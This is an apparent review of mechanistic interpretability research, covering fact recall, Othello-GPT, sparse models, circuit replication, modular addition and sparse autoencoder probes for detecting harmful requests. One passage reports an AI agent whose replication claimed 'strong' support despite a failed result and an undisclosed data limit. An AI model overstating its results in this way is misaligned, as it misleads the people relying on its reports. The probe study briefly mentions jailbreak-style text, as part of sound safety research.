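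Localisation went well again. Google DeepMind's second post in the series shows that a head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the athlete's name. When the team replaced the computation from that layer onwards with a linear readout built from the model's own weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Ablating the attention heads from layer 2 onwards also did little harm.

That left a very well-defined problem. The five remaining MLP layers had about 50,000 neurons in total. For a two-token name, their input was roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and their output was a choice between three sports. This cut-down model was still right 86% of the time.

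Adding up evidence from each name isn't enough. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but we can't infer from this that a Michael Duncan did too. So something in the five layers has to compute "Michael AND Jordan".

The team's first hypothesis was that many neurons each do this in a single step. A neuron could compute is_michael + is_jordan − 1 and output zero if the result is negative. It would then give 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith. Google DeepMind's third post describes three tests of this idea:

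- If every neuron works directly from the names, the five layers don't need one another's output. But when the team cut the connections between layers, performance dropped significantly.
- If a neuron recognises the person, it should matter equally for every fact about him. The team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Jordan. The effects were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers are both years.
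- If the neurons that feed the output do the AND themselves, it shouldn't already be present in their input.

The third test needed a measure of how much of an AND a neuron computes. Write E for the neuron's average activation:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(another first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, another surname) + E(neither)

A neuron that only adds up evidence from the two names scores 0, and a perfect AND scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In the median case, a neuron's own nonlinearity produced only about 23% of its excess, so most of it came from earlier layers. The team acknowledges that this test involved many subjective choices, but the three results together are good evidence against the single-step hypothesis.

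The second hypothesis was "hash and lookup", in which early layers scramble each name into a vector unrelated to any other athlete's, even one with the same surname, and later layers match the scrambled vectors to sports. A linear probe on the scrambling layers should predict the sport no better than chance, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Scrambling should also produce similar-sized outputs for known and unknown names, but the MLP layers produced larger outputs for known ones. One prediction did hold, since most of the layers went 60% to 70% of the way towards destroying the additive relation between the names.

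So the strict version is false. A looser version could still be true, in which early layers scramble names and also pick up some information about sports, but mainly because it is hard to think of a result that would contradict it.

The team briefly thought it had such a result. It had found a neuron in layer 5 that was more active for baseball players, and ablating it raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. After the team removed the part of each athlete's activation that lay along the directions of the other athletes' activations, the neuron could still pick out baseball players slightly better than chance. This seemed to show that the neuron used information specific to each person. One author later realised that noise in the activations could leave some shared "plays baseball" information behind, so the experiment couldn't separate the hypotheses, but the team published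 it anyway as a lesson.

The researchers gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of one person's full-time work, and one later wrote that it had taken much longer than it should have. Google DeepMind's fourth post gives two reasons for their pessimism. Whenever they refuted a hypothesis, similar ones remained possible and were often harder to test, and they saw no way to avoid "an endless sequence of ad hoc hypotheses".

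The researchers also came to doubt that the network had meaningful intermediate steps to find. When a task follows a rule, the steps of the rule give researchers something to look for, such as the edges in an image. No rule determines an athlete's sport from their name, so the network may have no such steps. In that case, each neuron is only a table with a number for each athlete, perhaps 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network adds up thousands of these tables so that the right sport scores highest.

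For pure memorisation, this argument is true almost by definition. It is weaker for athletes, since some surnames do hint at a sport, and it doesn't rule out some order in how the tables fit together. The team also had only 1,500 facts to explain 50,000 neurons, so many explanations could fit. But toy models trained on random labels were no easier to understand, even though the team could generate as much data as it liked for them. The team mentions these experiments in the series but told a reader that it left out the details because the results were uniformly negative.

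The paper recommends treating the early layers as a box that turns names into facts, and studying what later layers do with those facts. Two years later, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still called the mechanisms of fact storage unclear. They instead built MLPs that store facts by design.

### Many small rules for Othello

Nanda's 2023 sprint showed that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not how it computes the board state or derives the legal moves from it. Lin and colleagues (2024) investigated both questions in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from Nanda's training programme.

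They made more progress on legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs each make a particular move legal. The team looked for neurons that are active when one of a small group of these patterns is on the board and inactive otherwise, and found 610 that did this almost perfectly. In three of the layers alone, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns, or 90.6% by a looser standard. The neuron Nanda found, which detects one way for C0 to be legal, is of this kind.

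The evidence about how the model works out the board is thinner. Lin and colleagues found a circuit for whether a square is blank, and one detailed example of a rule about who owns a disc. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule also applies when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the mistake. The model's estimates for many squares go up and down from layer to layer, which is consistent with combining many unreliable rules. The team's best guess was that the model uses only a set of independent heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a short algorithm.

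Some readers who commented on the report doubted that a transformer could contain a much tidier algorithm, so the project may not have missed one. A person can find the legal moves by going through the squares one at a time, but a transformer has to make all the checks in one pass, with separate neurons for separate squares. Even a neat program would look like a heap of local checks if someone converted it to run this way. The model also can't start from its finished board for the previous move, because that board becomes available only in later layers, too late for the early layers that are working out the new one.

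A large circuit can still have a short explanation if a short description can generate its rules. If the rule for A4 is the same as the rule for other edge squares, only moved or rotated, then a few lines could describe hundreds of neurons. If each square has its own odd collection of rules, no such description exists. Lin and colleagues left open which of these is the case.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search by training small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

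They then ablated the neurons that their trees linked to one pattern, and repeated this for 48 squares away from the centre. When that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases, compared with 7.9% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules had identified the right neurons, but in about two-thirds of cases something other than those neurons still supported much of the prediction.

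The Othello finding is therefore better described as correct but incomplete than as a failure. Local rules explain part of what the network does, and nobody has shown that they explain all of it. The conclusion also may not hold for other games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, represents its own best future moves and relies on those representations in some positions.

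### Telling the diagnoses apart

Researchers give several explanations for partial results like these, and each calls for a different remedy.

One explanation is that the behaviour is spread over too many components for anyone to follow. This fits the athlete project but not the Chinchilla one, where 45 components did most of the last step and the difficulty was working out what they represented. A researcher can test this explanation by restoring the most important components to an ablated model a few at a time. If performance recovers only after thousands have been restored, the behaviour is spread out, at least when the model is divided into those components.

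A project may stall because it is studying the wrong units. Models seem to represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons, which researchers call superposition. A single neuron then takes part in several unrelated features. The baseball neuron, for example, was also active on "External" in "External Links". When many neurons each matter a little, the behaviour may really be spread out, or neurons may be the wrong units. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing learned features instead. If a few features can replace thousands of neurons and still pass ablation tests on new prompts, neurons were the wrong units.

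Anthropic's attribution graphs gave no satisfying insight on about three-quarters of prompts. Unexplained error in the replacement model may account for some of these failures, but it can't be the general reason that projects stall, because none of the three projects here trained a replacement model. Researchers who suspect this cause can train a more accurate replacement and see whether the missing steps appear.

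An explanation may also fit only the prompts used to develop it. This is the easiest possibility to test, since the researcher can write down what the explanation predicts for a new kind of input and try it. Without the test on random letters, "Nth item in the list" would have looked like a complete account of the Correct Letter heads.

The hardest claim to establish is that no short explanation exists, because a poor search would also fail to find one. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* describes a method that might provide independent evidence. Changing weights that the model uses for general computation affects its loss on many examples, while changing weights that store a memorised item affects its loss on only a few. If the weights behind a circuit that researchers can't explain mostly store memorised items, they have a reason to stop looking for a rule besides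 their own failure to find one. The five athlete layers would be a good place to try this.

### Models that are easier to interpret

Optimists think the units are most of the problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this view. The team, at OpenAI, trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a feature across many neurons. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

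One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the output.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and the model writes two if the average is high enough. This explanation predicts two mistakes. A very long nested list should dilute the average, so that the model closes it with one bracket, and stray open brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average, so that the model closes a simple list with two. The team tested both predictions, and the model made both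 mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists. The Chinchilla explanation failed a test of this kind.

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits in sparse models. Each took about one researcher-day, whereas the work on Chinchilla took many months. But they chose these three because the circuits looked simple, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. They don't expect anyone to train frontier models this way, and they haven't managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

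Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, and trained translations between the two sets of activations. When they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. A second example worked less well. They concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

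Finding a small circuit for a chosen task doesn't show that the rest of the model is as easy to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on ordinary text instead. They ablated a weight, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this should recover at least three-quarters of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else instead should recover no more than a quarter.

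| Share of non-zero weights with a rule that passed | OpenAI's sparse model | Pythia-70m, an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| On the text used to write the rule | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| On one new sample of text | 35.3% | 5.0% |
| Reliably, across ten new samples | 15.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the weights still have no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Nearly all of the apparent successes in the Pythia column disappeared, which shows the risk of checking an explanation on the examples that suggested it.

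Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better units without training a new model. It splits an existing model's weights into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Training chooses the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any given token, and any combination of the others can be removed. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) described the previous main method as impractical because it took too much compute and was sensitive to its settings. The paper introduced a version that could handle slightly larger models.

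Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. In the attention layers, a piece typically spanned several heads, so heads may be the wrong units too. When the team repeated the decomposition with up to four times as many pieces available, the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features whenever they had room for more, which makes it harder to believe that each feature corresponds to something in the model.

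The main drawback so far is lower accuracy. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The team also searched for the most damaging ways to alter the supposedly unimportant pieces. The model's predictions held up fairly well against a 20-step search but broke down completely at 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every such change. Still, if altering the supposedly unimportant pieces can ruin the output, some of them may matter after all. Pythia 2.8B is about 40 times larger than this model, so nobody yet knows whether these units would give a short explanation of how it recalls athletes' sports.

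## Do published circuits hold up when others check them?

When researchers say that a circuit has replicated, they may mean that its code runs on someone else's computer, that the code reproduces the published numbers, that the circuit also works on new prompts or in other models, or that the explanation of what its parts compute is right. A circuit can meet some of these standards and not others. For example, the code may run and reproduce the published numbers even if the explanation is wrong.

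### Running the code and getting the same numbers

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 interpretability projects in *The Story is Not the Science*. Ten were repositories that human researchers published with their papers. An AI agent produced the other 20. In ten of these it tried to replicate known results, such as the IOI circuit, and in the other ten it worked on open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. A separate evaluation agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, reran the code and marked each project against a checklist.

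Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. 80% had at least one coherence failure, meaning the conclusions didn't match the results or the code didn't follow the plan.

Both figures make the results look worse than they are. The team ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as passed only if the project passed it every time. The reproducibility checks also penalise redundant code, so a project could fail for copying a block of code instead of writing a function. Human judges using the same checklist agreed with the agent about redundancy in only 30% to 40% of projects.

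All 20 agent projects and four of the ten human repositories failed the check for error bars or significance tests. That is 24 of 30, or 80%, which is enough to account for the whole coherence figure.

The human repositories passed 78.9% of the checks on average, only slightly more than the agent's replications (75.0%) and open-ended projects (75.7%). All the failures to generalise to a new model, new data or a similar task were in human repositories, partly because their code was often a demonstration written for one architecture.

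Apart from missing error bars, the most common problem was code that didn't run properly. Checks for this failed 60% of the time, often because of missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. One human repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in its paper. Another included a notebook that wouldn't open because its file was missing closing brackets. Faults like these waste other people's time, but they are weak evidence of whether a finding is true.

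Two of the agent's replications had more serious faults. In one, a correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on the rerun because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, a limit that was not disclosed. In the other, the agent reported that the results "strongly" supported the hypothesis even though its version of the IOI circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference.

The study's human judges were three of its own authors, and each project had only one judge. The evaluation agent caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 more, but the same judges also rated the agent's work. Most of the human repositories weren't about circuits. One was about editing facts in a model, for example, and another was about a chess network, so the study is better evidence about the state of interpretability code than about whether circuits are real. Checking a human repository took a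 judge 3.35 hours on average, which may be why peer reviewers rarely do it.

### The IOI circuit on new sentences

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small solves the IOI task by ruling out any name that occurs more than once. If so, the model should be unable to choose between the names when both occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by inserting "Mary was happy" into the usual sentence, just before John gives the drink.

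Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences and taken the extra errors as support for their explanation. But their algorithm would rule out both names in such sentences, so the model should do no better than chance. Nainani and colleagues found that it still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. They also added a third "Mary" to some sentences. A model that suppressed the most repeated name would then answer "John", but GPT-2 small still favoured "Mary" on average.

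They then ran the published circuit on the same sentences, with everything outside it ablated:

| How often the right name occurs | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, published circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (the original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The first row is close to the original 3.56 and 87%, so the numbers replicated. In the other two rows, the circuit does better than the model it is meant to explain.

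The cause was the ablation. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive information from only one position, the second "John". The test replaces their input from every other position with average values, so they can't detect that "Mary" also occurs twice. Later heads then suppress John, which happens to be right, but in effect the ablation has determined which name the circuit avoids. Nobody could have noticed this on the original sentences, where John is the only repeated name.

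Nainani and colleagues next looked for circuits that behaved more like the full model. The circuit for two Marys used the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections, plus 10 more that carried information about the second "Mary" to the repetition detectors. The circuit for three Marys needed 20 more connections but no new heads. These circuits kept 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. The search began from the published circuit, which makes a high overlap more likely, but the team also ran path patching on every head in the model and found no strong candidates outside the original 26.

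The order of the names affected the model's output. With two Marys, the logit difference was about 2.8 when Mary came first in the sentence and 1.2 when John did. One Previous Token Head attended mostly to whichever name came first, so it may help the model choose. The three-step algorithm doesn't account for order. The heads and most of their functions therefore held up in this check, but the algorithm is at best an approximation that works when only one name is repeated. This evidence all comes from GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show whether other models solve the task the same way.

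### Statistical tests of six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests on six published circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights were written by a program, so the correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained models: the IOI circuit, a GPT-2 small circuit for choosing a later year, and two circuits from much smaller transformers, one for completing a Python function's documentation and one for continuing repeated text.

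The team began with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the team had added to it.

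The two artificial circuits passed all three tests. The repeated-text circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the Python circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and later-year circuits passed none.

Failing the equivalence test isn't very damaging, because a circuit that keeps 87% of the logit difference will probably score slightly below the model in far more than half of the comparisons. Failing minimality is more informative, because it means the circuit contains connections it doesn't need. The team could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the later-year circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

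Both circuits met a lower standard by being significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so the original researchers had clearly found something real. The two circuits from smaller transformers passed more of the strict tests, but that doesn't make them better research, because a tiny model has fewer places where a component could be missed. Passing the independence test also only means that the test detected no relationship, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often it would miss one.

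### Adding numbers on a circle

An explanation is easier to check when the task is simple enough to describe completely. The most closely studied example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a dial with 113 positions, using 30% of the possible pairs. The model soon memorised those pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

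The team's explanation was that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. It represents a number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. It then combines the two inputs using school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A similar identity gives sin(w(a + b)). The network then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score. With one frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network therefore adds scores from five frequencies, which widens the gap because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another.

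The evidence was unusually strong. A sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits significantly worsened the network's performance, while removing everything else cut the loss, a measure of error, by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely fitted a formula with a single frequency, including products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). The team described the algorithm as fully reverse engineered.

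The explanation also helped explain grokking. The team removed the five frequencies from the logits at different points in training and measured performance on the training examples. After about 1,400 passes, removing them hurt performance more and more, so the network was already relying on the circle method long before its accuracy on new pairs jumped.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks could add in a different way. They called the method above the Clock. It needs to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do because the weight it gives one number can depend on the other. They trained a network with fixed attention that always gave both numbers equal weight.

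That network averaged the two points on the circle instead. All pairs with the same sum have averages that lie on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum from the line. The team called this the Pizza, because the lines divide the disc into slices. It predicts a score with an extra factor:

score for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their positions average to the centre. The positions of 2 and 8 do too, so the network can't tell the two pairs apart, although their sums are 8 and 10. To distinguish them, it uses several circles with different frequencies. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

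When the team isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The team then trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and fully variable. The networks tended to switch from Pizza to Clock as attention became more variable, and wider networks switched at a higher level of variability. Many networks fitted neither description, and only about 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had circular representations by the team's strict standard. The Clock is therefore one of several ways small transformers add, rather than the only one.

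Two papers from an overlapping group, mostly at McGill University and Mila in Montreal, then questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza were really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked at what goes into each neuron before its nonlinear step. In the first layer, this was roughly one wave in a plus one wave in b, with no products:

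input to a neuron = cos(wa + first shift) + cos(wb + second shift)

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) proved that, given some assumptions about the shifts, neurons like these can't form the Clock's representation at that stage. If the two shifts are equal, the neurons form the Pizza's disc. The team found nearly the same disc in both a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

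Part of this disagreement probably comes from measuring in different places. Nanda and colleagues fitted their formula to the neurons' outputs, while the Montreal group fitted theirs to the neurons' inputs. A nonlinear function of a sum can contain products, just as (x + y)² contains 2xy, so both formulas could be good fits. Two networks can also share a disc but differ in other ways. For example, Zhong and colleagues found that swapping the roles of the network's two inputs made almost no difference to the gradients in their Pizza network but a large difference in their Clock network.

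McCracken and colleagues proposed a more general description that covers both methods. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that appears in every set. This predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the dial, and it did in the networks they trained. The result is useful, but a description broad enough to include both the Clock and the Pizza gives less detail about how any particular network works.

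### What survived of the modular addition account

The best-supported claim is that these networks rely on a few frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found the same sparse pattern in a transformer and two simpler networks without attention, but it trained only one of each for this test. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a model trained to add numbers shown as images also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

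The claim that the circuit forms before grokking has also held up. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40% of answers right. The researchers extracted the wave shifts from these networks' weights and used them to build idealised versions, which got 95.8% right, so the useful structure was there even though the networks couldn't use it. But the waves were nearly square rather than smooth, so the exact formulas from 2023 don't apply to every network.

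Barez and colleagues describe a related theory that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. This theory has passed a harder test by correctly predicting two new effects. One is that a network that has already grokked can go back to memorising if researchers continue training it on too little data.

Researchers still disagree about why training finds these frequencies. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the starting weights largely determine which one dominates. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier work hasn't fully explained why the data should lead to frequencies at all, since some of the theory assumes them from the start.

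The claim about the middle of the computation, where the network combines the two numbers, has needed the most revision. The 2023 team had good evidence about what the network reads in and what it writes out, but the team's ablations of the logits mainly tested what it writes out. Several ways of combining the numbers can produce similar logits, so those ablations couldn't show which one the network used.

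### Two explanations of the same network

A similar dispute later arose over networks trained to combine elements of a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks trained on this task represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices, which generalises adding angles.

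Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponded to a coset, which here is a set of rearrangements that share a feature, such as putting object 1 in position 5. Five objects have 25 possible object-position pairings, and knowing which ones hold identifies a rearrangement completely. The team argued that the network computes which pairings hold for the combined rearrangement and uses them to determine the answer.

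Stander and colleagues needed extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations differed. They concluded that even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the weights contain small sets of vectors, which both accounts had missed. The matrices from the first account shuffle the vectors within each set. This explains why one team saw matrices and the other saw neurons with a few distinct values.

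To test its explanation better, the team also wrote a program that uses the explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The program measures how far the network's weights differ from the explanation and allows for the largest drop in accuracy that the difference could cause. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true but useless, such as "at least 0% accurate".

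The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, and it ran three times as fast as trying every input. The team couldn't get any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. This is strong evidence that the new explanation is more complete, at least for those 45%. For the rest, the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or the program may have overestimated how much small irregularities in the weights reduce accuracy. The method would be much harder to apply to a language model, which is far larger and has no short list of possible inputs.

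### Induction heads

Induction heads are probably the most secure finding about language models in mechanistic interpretability. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it finds what followed "Durs" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "ley". It relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published the main study of these heads in 2022, and researchers have since found them in many other transformers.

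The existence of these heads and the two-step mechanism are well supported. The repeated-text circuit that came closest to the ideal in Shi and colleagues' tests was an induction circuit, though from a toy model. The same pairing in the IOI circuit is further evidence, because Wang and colleagues came across it while studying a different task.

Olsson and colleagues also made a broader claim, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They had strong causal evidence for this in small models without MLP layers but mostly correlational evidence in larger models, so the broader claim is much less secure.

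Identifying an induction head also doesn't establish what it does in a particular circuit. In the IOI circuit, these heads help the model avoid a repeated name, but on repeated text they make the model more likely to repeat what came next the first time.

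## Why did some teams cut back on sparse autoencoders and full reverse-engineering?

By late 2023, circuit projects built on attention heads and neurons had stalled often enough that many researchers wanted better units of analysis, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked like a way to get them. That October, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* showed that an SAE could split a small transformer's activations into directions that people could often label, such as one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. If this worked for any activation in any model, much other interpretability work would become easier. Google DeepMind's team spent most of 2024 on the idea. In March 2025 it made SAE research a lower priority, and by December it had also given up full reverse-engineering as its main goal.

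### A score to improve

Much of the SAE research in 2024 went into better designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Neel Nanda co-wrote the papers behind four of them, so the later doubts came partly from people who had helped build the method.

To compare designs, researchers usually fixed the sparsity (the average number of latents active on a token) and measured how accurately each SAE rebuilt the activations. A common score is:

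explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the squared distance averages 100 and the squared error averages 29, the score is 0.71. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average activation scores 0.

Researchers wanted to know whether an SAE's latents matched the concepts the model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts, and an SAE can get a better score by learning the wrong ones. Suppose a model has one direction for "red" and another for "square", and the training text is full of red squares. An SAE with a single "red square" latent can reconstruct those activations using one active latent instead of two. This makes the SAE sparser and keeps it just as accurate, even though the model has no "red square" concept.

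Nobody expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to reconstruct a model's activations perfectly, though that would have been impressive. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team admits that it didn't know what a lower but still non-zero reconstruction error meant, or how low the error had to be before an SAE became useful.

Researchers also scored how interpretable the latents were. Typically, a language model describes each latent, a test checks the description on new text, and the researchers average the results over all latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that this average can be very misleading. For example, most latents in an SAE could each respond to one pair of words, while a few uninterpretable latents do all the reconstruction. The average score would be high, but most of the latents active on any ordinary text would be uninterpretable.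 The team recommends giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

### Detecting harmful requests

The same notes, published in March 2025, report how SAEs performed on a practical task. The team wanted one that mattered to people outside interpretability and gave SAEs a fair chance of winning. It chose to detect whether a user was asking the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 for something harmful, regardless of whether the model would have complied.

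Some of the harmful requests included extra text meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and some of the harmless ones contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. They then tested the probes on another 3,850 examples, with requests from other datasets and kinds of extra text that were not in the training data.

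The team expected SAEs to do best on the unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it can use every number in the activation, including any that match the labels by chance. A probe limited to a few latents is less able to rely on such coincidences. If the latents matched real concepts, such as danger or violence, a sparse probe should pick out the relevant ones.

The probes that used latents did worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar data, where they were supposed to have the advantage. The team measured how often a probe scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents was almost perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data.

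The team then worried that the comparison was unfair, because it had trained its SAEs on ordinary text and they might have missed features that matter only in conversation. Training new SAEs on chats helped. Fine-tuning the old ones on a smaller amount of chat data was easier and worked about as well, but it closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

Another experiment suggested that SAEs lose information a probe needs on unfamiliar data, even when they lose little of what it needs on familiar data. The team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. The probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data. On unfamiliar data, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one.

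In hindsight, Smith and colleagues weren't sure that even a perfect SAE should have outperformed the linear probe. "Harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of many concepts, in which case no small set of latents could capture it. Or it may be a simple concept that these SAEs missed, and better training might help. Or the SAEs may represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, in which case a sparse probe wouldn't favor the real ones. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations. It did show that the linear probe, which also takes much less compute, is the better choice for detecting harmful requests in this model.

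### Better baselines, worse results

Kantamneni and colleagues studied the same question on 113 datasets, using Gemma 2 and a Llama model of similar size. The tasks included judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page and whether one sentence logically followed from another. This is a much broader test, but it isn't fully independent because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects.

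The team imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods on validation data and uses the best one, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved the test score. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score would have fallen slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't help when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons with a standard linear probe, an SAE probe showed no advantage on data with wrong labels or on data that differed from the training set.

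One latent that seemed to mean "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences. When the team translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Someone reading its label would have expected it to detect the French phrase too.

The project's most useful lesson is that SAE probes should be compared with baselines that can use the same tokens. With activations from the last token, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of datasets. Anthropic had reported slightly better results for SAEs when it combined information from the whole prompt, so the team tried that, taking each latent's highest value on any token. The SAE win rate rose to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. When the team let those probes learn which tokens to use, the SAE win rate dropped to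 8.7%.

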